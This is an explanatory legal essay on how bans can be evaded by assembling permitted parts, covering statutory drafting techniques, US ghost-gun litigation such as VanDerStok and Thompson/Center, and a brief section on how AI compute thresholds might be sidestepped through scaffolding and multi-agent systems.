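# Building banned things from permitted parts: firearms, chemicals, exports and AI agents

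## How trade in permitted parts can defeat a ban on the whole

Many laws ban a finished object, such as a machine gun, nerve agent or missile guidance system, or allow it only under licence. If the parts are sold in ordinary trade, someone can buy them legally and separately, then put them together. Component-based evasion means obtaining a banned or licensed thing this way, from parts that no rule controls. It has a long history in firearms, drug chemistry and the arms trade, and legislators have rewritten many statutes in response. The issue has recently arisen in artificial intelligence, where some proposals would cap the computation used for any one model.

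Whether trade in permitted parts can defeat a ban depends mostly on how the ban defines the forbidden item. An invented example about engines shows this more clearly than a real one, because few people have strong feelings about engines.

### Two engines on one shaft

Suppose a country bans engines above 100 kilowatts (kW). A buyer who wants about 120 kW buys two legal 60 kW engines and couples them to a single driveshaft. If the coupling wastes 5% of the power, she gets 114 kW, which is still above the limit. She has done what the legislators wanted to prevent, but she may not have broken the law.

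Suppose the ban is a list of forbidden models. Neither of her engines is on it, so the coupled pair is lawful. A new 130 kW engine is also lawful until an official adds it to the list. A dealer can check a name against a list in a minute, but a list is a poor definition. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) cites ISO 704, an international standard on defining technical concepts, under which a bare list of instances is inadequate because a definition should identify the features that distinguish a thing from similar things.

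A better rule is a power threshold that bans any engine above 100 kW, whatever it is called. The new factory's engine is then illegal as soon as it is built. The coupled pair remains lawful as long as "an engine" means one block with one crankshaft. A prosecutor could reasonably argue that the pair is itself a 114 kW engine, and if the statute has no provision on coupling, a court would have to decide.

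The drafters then add a rule that engines coupled to one shaft count as one engine. The buyer now breaks the law only when she finishes coupling the engines. It is still lawful to sell, buy and store a crate containing two engines and a coupling, so the seller never commits an offence. A builder can also avoid the rule by having each engine drive a generator and using both generators to power one electric motor. The machine does much the same work with no shaft between the engines.

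A rule on engines that are easily coupled applies earlier, before anyone has joined them. If the engines in the crate have matching flanges and can be coupled in an hour with a wrench, the crate counts as an engine above the limit, and its seller is liable. The rule probably doesn't cover two old engines from different makers that would take three weeks in a machine shop to couple. It is unclear whether it covers engines that would take two days. A farmer who runs two identical engines on separate pumps may be breaking the law without knowing it.

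The last option is a rule based on purpose, under which nobody may buy or sell engines in order to get more than 100 kW out of them together. The farmer does not break this rule, but the buyer does, even if she uses mismatched engines or the generator trick. However, whether the same crate is lawful now depends on what the person buying or selling it intends, so the prosecution has to prove a state of mind. *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, describes a hierarchy of mental states that American courts often use. A person acts purposely if they want the result, and knowingly if they are all but certain of it without wanting it. They act recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway, and negligently if they are unaware of a risk that a reasonable person would have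 noticed. A dealer who hears the buyer describe her project has knowledge, and one who sells matched pairs to a racing club every week and never asks about them may be reckless, but a rule limited to purpose covers neither dealer.

The table assumes that each of the last three rules comes on top of the 100 kW threshold.

| Rule | New 130 kW engine | Two 60 kW engines crated with a coupling | The same two, coupled | Two 60 kW engines on separate pumps |
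|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned models | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Threshold per engine | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful, unless the pair is "an engine" | Lawful |
| Coupled engines added up | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Engines easily coupled | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful | Uncertain |
| Buyer's purpose | Unlawful | Unlawful if the buyer means to couple them | Unlawful | Lawful |

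### Six drafting techniques

Legislators and treaty drafters have developed six techniques for closing gaps of this kind, often in combination.

Moving from the list to the threshold is a simple case of *class-wide control*, a rule that covers every member of a described family, including those not yet made. The description can be a number, as here, or a structure, such as every engine built on a certain block, whatever its badge. Class-wide control deals well with substitutes but does little about assembly, because each 60 kW engine is outside the family.

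A *functional definition* classifies a thing by what it does, or what its maker designed it to do, rather than by its name or form. "Any arrangement of machines that delivers more than 100 kW to a single load" would cover the big engine, the coupled pair and the version with generators. For fast-changing technology, Sun and colleagues recommend legal definitions that describe functions and leave methods open. They also want each element to correspond to something an official can observe or document. A definition of engines can easily meet both demands, since a test bench measures power in kilowatts. Meeting both is harder where there is no agreed way to measure the function.

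The rule on easily coupled engines is a *readily-convertible test*, which treats an unfinished thing as finished if completing it takes little time, skill or equipment. The US Gun Control Act contains such a test, covering any weapon that "may readily be converted to expel a projectile" (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). In 2022 the federal firearms agency, the ATF, defined "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy" and listed factors for judging it, including the expertise and equipment required, the availability of missing parts, and the expense. Those factors would distinguish the crate with matching flanges from the three-week job, but they would be of little help in classifying the two-day job.

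The same Act also *controls a key part*. The frame or receiver, which houses a gun's firing mechanism, counts as a firearm even when a dealer sells it alone. This approach works best when the whole cannot function without the part and the part has few other uses. For the coupled engines, the obvious part to control is the coupling. But if every tractor contains the same coupling, the rule would end up regulating every tractor. Controlling a key part also gives sellers a reason to sell it almost finished, which is how gun kits became a legal problem.

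A *combination-of-parts clause* treats a set of parts in one person's possession as the banned whole. The buyer would break the law when the second engine and the coupling arrived in her garage, before she assembled anything, and the difficulty of assembly need not matter. Two friends with one engine each may escape the clause because neither has the complete set, unless it also covers joint possession.

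The *catch-all clause*, which comes from export control, requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows of a prohibited end use or the government has told the exporter of one. It is a purpose rule that puts the duty on the seller. Government notice also makes the seller's knowledge easier to prove, because once a ministry has written to the engine dealer about a particular customer, the dealer can hardly claim not to have known.

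### Licences, doubtful wording and vagueness

A ban forbids something to everyone, or to everyone outside a few exempt groups. A licensing rule forbids it only to people without permission, and usually requires applicants to identify themselves, keep records or pass a check. An overly broad definition does less harm in a licensing rule. If the farmer's pumps are wrongly covered, he has to fill in a form, whereas under a ban he loses them and may face prosecution. Drafters can therefore use wider wording in a licensing law than in a ban. When people evade a licensing rule through parts, the authorities lose the record and the check as well as control of the object.

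Breaking either sort of rule may be a crime, and American courts then apply doctrines that favour clear drafting. One is the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. In *United States v. Santos* (2008), one of the Congressional Research Service's examples, four of the nine Supreme Court justices used the rule to read "proceeds" in a money-laundering statute as net profits rather than gross receipts. If "engine" in the per-engine threshold can mean either a single block or a coupled pair, the buyer can likewise argue for the reading that acquits her.

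Courts now tend to apply lenity, the rule that unclear criminal laws are read in the defendant's favour, only after text, context and the other tools of interpretation have failed to settle the meaning. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) the Supreme Court declined to apply it to the ATF's rule because, in the majority's view, the statute's text, context and structure already decided the case. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought lenity should favour the narrower reading if any doubt remained. A SCOTUSblog commentary describes lenity as a rule about who bears the risk of uncertain criminal law, and criticises the justices for not yet settling when it applies. Lenity is therefore a risk for anyone drafting a ban on assembled things, but defendants cannot rely on it.

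*Vagueness* is a more drastic objection, because a court that accepts it can refuse to enforce the law at all. Due process requires a criminal statute to define an offense with "sufficient definiteness that ordinary people can understand what conduct is prohibited", a standard quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025). The statute must also give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement, which the Supreme Court treats as the more important requirement. Vagueness is hard to establish. Hard cases at the margin do not make a law vague, and the Court has seen nothing unfair in letting a person who deliberately goes close to the line bear the risk of crossing it, as a dealer would by designing crates to be almost, but not quite, easy to couple.

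Drafters can lower the risk further by adding an enumerated list or requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind. The list and the purpose rule each have obvious gaps when used alone, but they can support a broader definition.

The outcome also depends on what the challenger asks the court to do. A *facial challenge* attacks a rule as a whole, while an *as-applied challenge* attacks its use on one set of facts. Facial challenges are hard to win because the challenger normally has to show that "no set of circumstances exists" in which the law would be valid, or that it has no plainly legitimate reach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In free-speech cases, it can be enough to show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. If engine dealers brought a facial challenge to the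 "easily coupled" rule on the day it took effect, they would lose under the ordinary standard once the judge accepted that the crate with matching flanges plainly fell under it. The owner of the mismatched engines could still win his own case later. *VanDerStok* followed this pattern, although the dispute there was whether an agency's rule was consistent with its statute, not whether a law was constitutional. The challengers lost because the statute covered at least some kits, but the Court left open whether particular products might fall outside it.

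Vagueness cases fit this pattern less neatly. Some laws are vague only as applied to a particular person, as when one court ruled for a state police force's lead rifle instructor because no reasonable officer in his position could have told whether he had the "authority" required by a machine-gun law's police exemption. But in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause on its face, over a dissent, even though some conduct clearly fell within it. The clause covered crimes that present "a serious potential risk" of injury, and the majority found that phrase hopelessly indeterminate. A definition that depends on an open-ended estimate of risk is therefore more likely to be struck down as vague than one set in kilowatts.

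### AI models as parts

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, text or code. Most current models learn to do this from data, and *training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this learning takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators use training compute to identify models of concern. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that larger training runs have produced more capable models, and that more capable models bring larger risks. *Scaffolding* is ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns at a task. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an *AI agent* as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human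 oversight.

Under these definitions, the model is a component and the agent is the assembled machine. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, similarly describes models as "essential components" of AI systems. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's guidance, "AI agent" has no legal definition, but an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

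A legal limit on the training compute of each model is therefore like a threshold for each engine, which doesn't cover two engines coupled together. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, name scaffolding among the techniques that raise a model's capabilities after training without adding to its training compute. Several models can also work together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe four agents that produce a financial analysis. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and writes the summary. None of the four could do the whole job. The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that each agent has narrow abilities. A limit on single models might leave much more capable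 models on the market. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. That figure was the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked.

In one respect, the engine example makes the lawmakers' task look easier than it is for AI. Two engines with a power of 60 each produce 120 together, minus coupling losses, but nobody has a comparable way to add up the performance of models. Two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each have used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but together they may perform better or worse than one model trained with that amount, depending on the task and the scaffolding. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that copies of a digital agent may work on a problem together.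 If a hundred copies of one model did so, a rule that adds up training compute would have to count their single training run either once or a hundred times.

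## Unfinished gun frames and home-build kits

American firearms law combines two of these techniques. It controls one key part of every gun, and it covers weapons that an owner could readily convert to fire. In recent years companies began selling nearly finished frames, often in kits with everything else a buyer needed to make a pistol. They sold them without licences, serial numbers or background checks, which led to a dispute over how far the law extends to unfinished guns.

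### One controlled part in every gun

Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, shortly after the assassinations of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King. It had found that criminals could too easily get guns that the police could not trace, often by ordering them through the post to avoid state laws on sales in person. The Act's duties all depend on the word "firearm". The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the leading case on unfinished guns, begins from the statutory definition, which has four branches:

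- (A) any weapon, "including a starter gun", that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so;
- (B) the frame or receiver of any such weapon;
- (C) any silencer or muffler;
- (D) any destructive device, a category that includes grenades.

A business that makes, imports or deals in firearms needs a federal licence and must keep records of its sales. It must run a background check before it hands a gun to a private buyer, which is meant to keep guns from people barred from having them, such as convicted felons. Makers and importers must also mark each gun's frame or receiver with a serial number. The serial number and sales records let police trace a gun found at a crime scene to its maker and then to its first buyer. None of these duties apply to someone who builds a gun at home for personal use, because that person is not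 in the business of making guns.

The 1938 federal law covered "any part or parts" of a gun, so a loose spring was arguably a firearm. In 1968 Congress narrowed this to the frame or receiver. The Court presumed that Congress chose this part because of its special role in building a gun. Justice Thomas, who dissented in *VanDerStok*, explained that every gun has a frame or receiver because a weapon that fires by explosion needs something to set off the charge and something to seal the chamber, and this part houses both.

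Regulating the frame rather than every part keeps the law fairly light. Hunters and gunsmiths can buy barrels, triggers, stocks and magazines like any other goods, and ATF accepts that it has no authority over those parts on their own. But whether the law applies then depends almost entirely on when a piece of metal or plastic counts as a frame.

### Stopping just short of a frame

Few people could exploit this in 1968 because, according to ATF, milling equipment, materials and designs were too expensive for individuals to make reliable guns at home. Reinforced polymers and 3D printing changed that, and sellers began to offer nearly finished frames for buyers to complete. The trade often calls these "80%" frames, a sales term with no legal meaning.

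Sellers could find out roughly where the boundary lay by sending ATF a sample, which the agency would compare with a finished firearm of the same type and classify in writing. As early as the 1990s, ATF classified some unfinished frames as firearms. But it examined only the frame and ignored any tools or templates in the same box. A company could therefore design a frame that was just short of being regulated and pack it with whatever the buyer needed to finish it.

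Polymer80, a Nevada company that became the best-known seller, relied on ATF's letters. In its *Amended Memorandum of Law* (2021), the company defended three of the letters as lawful and argued that its blanks "could never be" frames or receivers in the legal sense, even when finished. Another seller, JSD, faced a negligence claim after it sold a kit to a minor. In its *Motion for Summary Disposition* (2024), JSD argued that it was "perfectly legal" to sell him the kit and an unfinished frame without checking his age, and that the only unlawful step was making them into a firearm.

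At oral argument in *VanDerStok*, according to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript, the government quoted some sellers' advertisements, which called the products "ridiculously easy to assemble and dummy-proof" and promised a working gun within 15 minutes of opening the post, with no serial number, background check or records. Guns without serial numbers, which the police cannot trace, are usually called *ghost guns*. Law enforcement agencies asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of them in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government described its efforts to identify their owners as "almost entirely futile".

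### What ATF changed in 2022

In April 2022, ATF issued a rule, effective that August, that expanded the definition of "firearm" to cover more products. Their sellers needed licences and had to mark the products with serial numbers, keep sales records and run background checks. The rule did not ban kits or stop people from making their own guns.

Under one change, a weapon parts kit counted as a firearm if its maker designed it to become a working gun, or if a buyer could readily complete or assemble it into one. ATF listed eight factors for judging "readily": time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of other parts, expense, the scope of the remaining work, and feasibility. The list is not exhaustive, and ATF gave no factor a fixed weight and set no cut-off in minutes or dollars.

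The other main change applied the same test to the frame or receiver itself, including one that is "partially complete, disassembled, or nonfunctional". When classifying such an object, ATF's director may now consider any templates, jigs (guides for tools), instructions or marketing materials that the seller supplies with it or otherwise makes available, so its legal status can depend on what is sold with it. This addressed the sale of unregulated frames with the means to finish them. Thomas reproduced two pictures from an ATF letter to dealers, showing two identical unfinished receivers, one of which counted as a firearm under the rule because it came with a jig and drill bits.

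ATF also needed a lower limit, because without one a steel mill might have counted as a gun maker. The rule applies only once an object is "clearly identifiable as an unfinished component part of a weapon". It does not cover castings, forgings, unmachined bodies, blocks of metal or liquid polymer.

### How the Supreme Court read the Act

Gun makers and home gunsmiths sued before the rule took effect, and in 2023 a federal district judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, set it aside. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, largely agreed and called the rule "in direct contravention of the legislature's will". It held that branch (A) covered no parts kit, however complete, and that branch (B) covered only finished frames. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in March 2025. Because this was a facial challenge, the rule would survive if the Act covered even some kits and some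 unfinished frames.

Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion tested the rule on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained everything needed for a semiautomatic pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public videos. To fall under branch (A), the kit had to be a "weapon" that could fire, was designed to fire, or could readily be converted to fire.

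Gorsuch began with ordinary language to decide whether the kit was a weapon. "Weapon" is an *artifact noun*, a word for something that people make, and such words usually refer to a thing's intended function. People often use them for unfinished things if the function is clear. A writer may ask for opinions on her "novel" when she has only a manuscript, and someone may say he bought a table at IKEA although hours of assembly remain. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. Gorsuch reasoned that the kit is a weapon in the same way, and that its name leaves no doubt about its function.

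Gorsuch relied more on the starter gun, which fires blanks at sporting events and has a blocked barrel, yet is listed as a weapon in the Act. It can't fire a bullet and nobody designed it to, so it can come under the Act only because someone could readily convert it. An earlier appeals court had found that a person with no special knowledge could do this in less than an hour. By listing this borderline case, Congress gave later judges a benchmark for the otherwise vague word "readily". Gorsuch reasoned that if an hour's work counts as "ready" conversion, so does 21 minutes'.

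The plaintiffs' best argument relied on other parts of the statute. Congress defined destructive devices to include a "combination of parts" from which someone could readily assemble one, and used similar words for silencers, but branch (A) has no such phrase. Gorsuch agreed that branch (A) is therefore narrower than those provisions, but he denied that the missing phrase shows how narrow branch (A) is or that it excludes every kit.

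For frames, the majority's example was a partly finished Polymer80 frame that a novice could complete within minutes. "Frame" is also an artifact noun, and Congress used "frame or receiver" loosely a few sections away in the same Act. That provision requires a serial number on the "frame or receiver" of every firearm, including silencers, which have no frame in the usual sense, and weapons whose frames are unfinished. ATF had treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades, and the plaintiffs conceded at argument that they had no "quarrel" with that practice. Gorsuch thought the concession nearly decided the point.

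He also acknowledged that a kit may be so incomplete or so hard to assemble that nobody could fairly call it a weapon, just as a heap of sand stops being a heap once someone removes enough grains. The Court did not say where a kit reaches that point, or decide whether ATF may take jigs, tools and instructions into account.

| Item | Under ATF's 2022 rule | In *VanDerStok* |
|---|---|---|
| Complete kit that a novice finished in 21 minutes | Firearm | Covered by the Act |
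| Frame that a novice can finish within minutes | Firearm | Covered by the Act |
| Less finished receiver, sold with a jig | Firearm | Not decided |
| The same receiver, sold alone | Not a firearm | Not decided |
| Kit that lacks essential parts and needs an expert | Depends on the eight factors | Not decided |
| Separate barrel, trigger, stock or magazine | Not a firearm | ATF conceded it has no authority |

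Thomas thought the majority had rewritten the Act. Of the four branches, only (B), on frames, has no words extending it to unfinished or unassembled things, and courts normally presume that such an omission is deliberate. ATF itself had told another court in a January 2021 brief that being readily convertible does not make an unfinished frame a firearm. Thomas saw no reason to read a criminal statute the way people talk about IKEA furniture. He treated the starter gun as an oddity that Congress had added by name, and pointed out that it usually has a working frame, which a kit lacks. Other provisions refer to carrying a firearm concealed or unloading it, which makes little sense for a box of parts. He also relied on *Thompson/Center*, a 1992 case about a pistol sold with a conversion kit, and warned that the majority's logic might make ordinary semiautomatic rifles count as machine guns.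 The majority answered that the machine-gun law is a separate statute with different wording.

The holding on kits is more secure than the holding on frames. Congress wrote "may readily be converted" into branch (A), so that branch must cover some unfinished weapons. The frame provision has no such phrase, so the majority relied on neighbouring provisions, ATF's past practice and a concession by the plaintiffs' lawyer to conclude that it covers some unfinished frames.

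Justice Alito dissented on narrower grounds. He agreed that the Act covers the majority's two examples, which he considered extreme. He would have joined the opinion if he had been sure that the court should apply the test for facial challenges, under which a regulation survives if any of its applications is lawful. But the parties had barely argued the point, and he wrote that under this test almost nobody could ever have a regulation set aside for exceeding an agency's powers. Thomas illustrated the same concern with a regulation that defined "motorcycle" as any motorised vehicle, which would plainly be wrong even though it would correctly cover motorcycles.

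### The constitutional ruling of August 2026

The Supreme Court had decided only what the Act permits, and the case went back to O'Connor with the constitutional questions open. The remaining plaintiffs were Defense Distributed, a company that sells gun-making kits and publishes designs for printable guns, and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On 17 August 2026 O'Connor ruled for them in *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*. He held that the provisions on kits and unfinished frames were too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms, according to Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026).

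O'Connor's vagueness reasoning focused on the eight factors. Because the list is open and nothing fixes how the factors weigh against each other, he wrote, the test comes down to "guesswork and intuition" (Josh C, *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*). He also objected to the phrase "clearly identifiable", under which an object becomes regulated "at some unknown point" between a block of metal and a finished gun. *Federal Judge Rules ATF Frame-and-Receiver Rule Unconstitutional in Defense Distributed Case* (Crump, 2026) adds that ATF's freedom to consider jigs, instructions and marketing was a major part of the problem. The opinion said the rule left the decision to "the subjective determination of the ATF", a passage quoted in *SCOTUS Statutory Ruling Not the Final Word on Biden-Era “Frame or Receiver” Rule* (2026), a comment from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of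 the National Rifle Association. Gorsuch had left the same uncertainty for later cases about particular products, but O'Connor thought it was a reason not to enforce the provisions against these plaintiffs at all.

A good reply is that "readily" is Congress's own word and has been in the Act since 1968. Courts have applied it to actual guns, including the starter gun that can be converted in less than an hour, and a list of factors surely makes it more definite. ATF cited older decisions of this kind. Defense Distributed's *Reply ISO MPI* (2025), a brief supporting its request for an injunction, urged O'Connor not to follow them, quoting an appeals judge who had called such precedents a "mishmash".

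Two of the *VanDerStok* concurrences also help the government. Justice Kavanaugh accepted that the line is "not entirely clear", but noted that the Act punishes breaches of the licensing, record-keeping and serial-number duties only if a person acts "willfully", which means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. A seller who honestly misjudges a borderline frame commits no crime under those provisions. Justice Sotomayor added that a maker in doubt can ask ATF to classify a product, and that failing to ask might be evidence of willfulness. Kavanaugh noted that this protection does not extend to the background-check rule, which a seller breaks by acting "knowingly", a standard that requires knowledge of the facts but not of the law. The government told the Court that it would "likely" not prosecute someone unaware of breaking the law, but it did not make a binding promise.

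The reply works best for complete kits, because it is hard to argue that a seller could not tell whether the law covered a kit that takes 21 minutes to build. The frame provision is more open to challenge, because Congress did not write "readily" into branch (B), and under ATF's version a seller can change an object's legal status by changing its advertisement. An appeals court could reasonably treat kits and frames differently, and would probably look closely at how much work each of Defense Distributed's products requires.

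The Second Amendment holding rests on *Bruen*, a 2022 Supreme Court decision. Under *Bruen*, if the Amendment's text covers some conduct, the government must show that a restriction on it fits the nation's historical tradition of regulating firearms. O'Connor wrote that the parties "do not appear to dispute" that the text covers making and repairing guns. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor answered that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, not to trace home-made guns, and that making one's own firearms had been "common and indeed foundational to establishing our Nation".

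Eric Tirschwell, director of Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group, disputes the premise. He told Reuters that nobody has a Second Amendment right to buy or sell an untraceable kit without a background check. On this view, the rule regulates commerce and leaves home gunmaking alone, since a hobbyist can buy the same kit from a licensed dealer after passing a check. In *Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court described conditions on the commercial sale of arms as presumptively lawful. The burden also looks small for some builders. CAT Outdoors' *The Ghost Gun Rule Survived the Supreme Court* (2026), an article by a gun enthusiast who welcomed the ruling, notes that a finished, serial-numbered receiver for a common rifle costs about $40 through a licensed dealer. O'Connor answered that restricting access to the necessary components infringes the right to make a gun. Much therefore depends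 on whether a court treats the claimed right as a right to make a gun or a right to buy its parts without a check.

The ruling has limited practical effect because it protects only Defense Distributed, the Foundation and the Foundation's current and future members from federal enforcement of the two provisions. The rule still applies to everyone else, although anyone can become a "future member" by joining. The injunction covers four Defense Distributed products: an unfinished pistol frame, a build kit, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. The plaintiffs lost three administrative law claims. Crump reports that O'Connor found ATF had adequately explained its change of position by pointing to new technology and crime data.

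An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit. The Justice Department under President Trump had defended the rule in court, but it had announced no appeal when Crump wrote on 23 August. Its earlier defence is only weak evidence that it would appeal. In September, CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the president had told the department not to appeal a different ruling that relaxed gun restrictions.

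### Tracing figures, sellers and state laws

It is much harder to say whether the 2022 rule reduced the supply of ghost guns. The number that police submitted for tracing rose about twelvefold between 2017 and 2021, or roughly 86% a year on average. Growth slowed to an average of about 19% a year after 2021, and ATF counted more than 27,000 for 2023, the first full year under the rule.

The slowdown is what one would expect if the rule worked, but it could also reflect the general decline in gun violence after 2021. Because the figures count requests, they also rise when more police forces learn to recognise ghost guns and send them in. Kits sold before August 2022 will keep turning up for years, which could hide a real fall in sales. A convincing study would have to compare states that already restricted kits with states that did not, before and after the federal rule. It would need data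 on when people bought the kits as well as when police found the guns.

The city of Los Angeles sued Polymer80, which agreed to a $5 million settlement in 2023. The company closed in 2024, before the Supreme Court ruled on its kit. If fewer of its pistols enter circulation, civil suits against sellers may have contributed as much as ATF.

Several states have their own laws, which the Texas ruling leaves in place, as All3DP's *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun* points out. Nevada's law shows that a definition of an unfinished frame can survive a vagueness challenge. It applies once most of the major machining operations are complete, and in 2024 the Nevada Supreme Court rejected Polymer80's claim that this was too vague. That wording also leaves hard cases, but they concern the state of the object, which a machinist can inspect, rather than how it is advertised.

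### Home printing and milling

The 2022 rule does not cover the raw material a person buys to print a frame from plastic or mill one from a solid block, and a private maker needs no licence. The rule still applies to anyone who goes into business selling what they make, and people barred from having guns may not keep one they have made. But there is no seller of gun parts to run a check or keep a record.

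For now, a licensing rule for kits has some effect because kits save effort. With a kit, the novice in ATF's test needed 21 minutes and common tools, while someone starting from raw material needs a suitable machine and more skill. The rule therefore affects impulsive or unskilled buyers more than determined ones. As machines become cheaper and more automated, fewer people will need a kit.

Some states now regulate the designs and the machines. New Jersey restricts the distribution of files for printing guns, and Defense Distributed spent eight years challenging its law as a limit on free speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously upheld the dismissal of that case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that the First Amendment can protect computer code, but ruled against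 the company because it had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive. The decision is therefore narrower than the headline of AmmoLand's *Third Circuit Rules 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Not Protected Speech* (2026) suggests, and another company with better facts might succeed.

New York has passed a law aimed at blocking the 3D printing of guns. Such a law affects all printer owners, most of whom will never make a gun, and someone still has to decide which shapes count as gun parts. All3DP notes that this decision involves a distinction much like the one O'Connor found too indefinite in ATF's rule.

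## A gun kit with both lawful and unlawful uses

A buyer could make only a pistol from the Polymer80 kit. A kit is harder to classify when its parts can make either an ordinary gun or one that the law restricts heavily, as in the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co* (1992).

Thompson/Center Arms made the Contender, a single-shot pistol with a removable grip and a 10-inch barrel. For a short time it also made a kit containing a shoulder stock, a 21-inch barrel and a wooden piece that fits under the barrel. Fitting the whole kit turned the pistol into a long rifle, but attaching the stock while keeping the 10-inch barrel turned it into a short-barrelled rifle.

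Only the short-barrelled rifle came under the National Firearms Act (NFA), a 1934 statute that is stricter than the Gun Control Act. The NFA covers rifles with barrels under 16 inches, machine guns, silencers and a few other kinds of weapon, but not ordinary pistols or long rifles. Making one of these weapons required government approval and a tax, which was $200 in 1992. Possessing an unregistered one can bring ten years in prison.

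ATF told the company that the pistol and the kit together were a short-barrelled rifle. The company paid the tax, failed to get a refund and sued. It lost in the Claims Court but won in the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, which held that nobody "makes" a short-barrelled rifle until someone assembles it. The Supreme Court then had to decide whether a company could make a regulated gun just by packing its parts together.

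### The trouble with both sides' rules

*United States, Petitioner v. Thompson/Center Arms Company* (1992), the transcript of the US Supreme Court hearing, shows that neither side had an easy answer. The government's lawyer compared the kit to a new bicycle, which is still a bicycle even if the buyer has to attach the handlebars. Fitting the stock took less than five minutes. He argued that if the law required final assembly, a gang could fill a warehouse with weapons that each lacked one piece. A justice replied that criminals could do that anyway by buying barrels, stocks and receivers separately.

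The government's rule also put people who owned two lawful guns at risk of breaking the law. Someone with a complete Contender pistol and Contender rifle has every part of a short-barrelled rifle. ATF had accepted since 1985 that owning both guns was lawful, but the government's lawyer thought that selling both to one customer in pieces might not be. Justice Scalia pointed out that, under the rule, an owner who took the two guns apart to clean them would possess an illegal weapon.

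The company's rule, by contrast, was too narrow. Justice Stevens asked about a box that held only a receiver, a short barrel and a shoulder stock, which could make only a short-barrelled rifle. The company's lawyer first answered "maybe", then conceded that, on his reading, the box was not a rifle. Yet he accepted two tax rulings from 1961 that treated a pistol with a quickly attachable stock as a short-barrelled rifle, even when the stock was not attached.

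### Three answers from nine justices

Justice Souter, writing for himself and two others, took a middle position. The Act defines "make" to include manufacturing, putting together and "otherwise producing" a weapon. He reasoned that producing some unassembled sets of parts must count as making a weapon, because if only final assembly counted, the words other than "putting together" would add nothing.

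He thought two kinds clearly did. One is a set that can be assembled only into a regulated gun, like the box in Stevens's question. The other is a complete, unregulated gun packed with parts that have "no use in association with the gun except to convert it". An example is a pistol with a matching shoulder stock but no long barrel.

The Contender kit was different because its owner could lawfully use the stock with the 21-inch barrel. Souter found the Act ambiguous about such a kit and applied the rule of lenity in the company's favour. Although this was a civil suit over a tax, the same definition applies in criminal cases. NFA offences do not require willfulness, so an owner could go to prison without knowing that the law covered his kit.

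Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, also relied on lenity but found a different ambiguity. He doubted that a "rifle" included unassembled parts, because Congress had mentioned parts when it defined other weapons. The Act also requires that a rifle be "intended to be fired from the shoulder", and Thompson/Center intended its gun to be fired that way only with the long barrel. Halbrook, the company's lawyer in the case, writes in his analysis, *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co*, that the stock carried a carved warning against using it with a barrel under 16 inches.

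Justice White and three other justices dissented. They would have held that the company made a short-barrelled rifle when it produced and packed parts that a buyer could readily assemble into one. Stevens, who joined the dissent, added that he would have applied the rule of lenity if this had been a criminal case.

| Parts in one package | Souter (3 justices) | Scalia (2) | White (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
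| Parts that make only a short-barrelled rifle | Regulated | Not until assembled | Regulated |
| A pistol and a matching stock, with no long barrel | Regulated | Not until assembled | Regulated |
| The Contender and its kit | Not until assembled | Not until assembled | Regulated |

The company won by five votes to four. But seven justices agreed that some unassembled parts count as a regulated gun, so the decision did little to help sellers whose kits had no lawful use.

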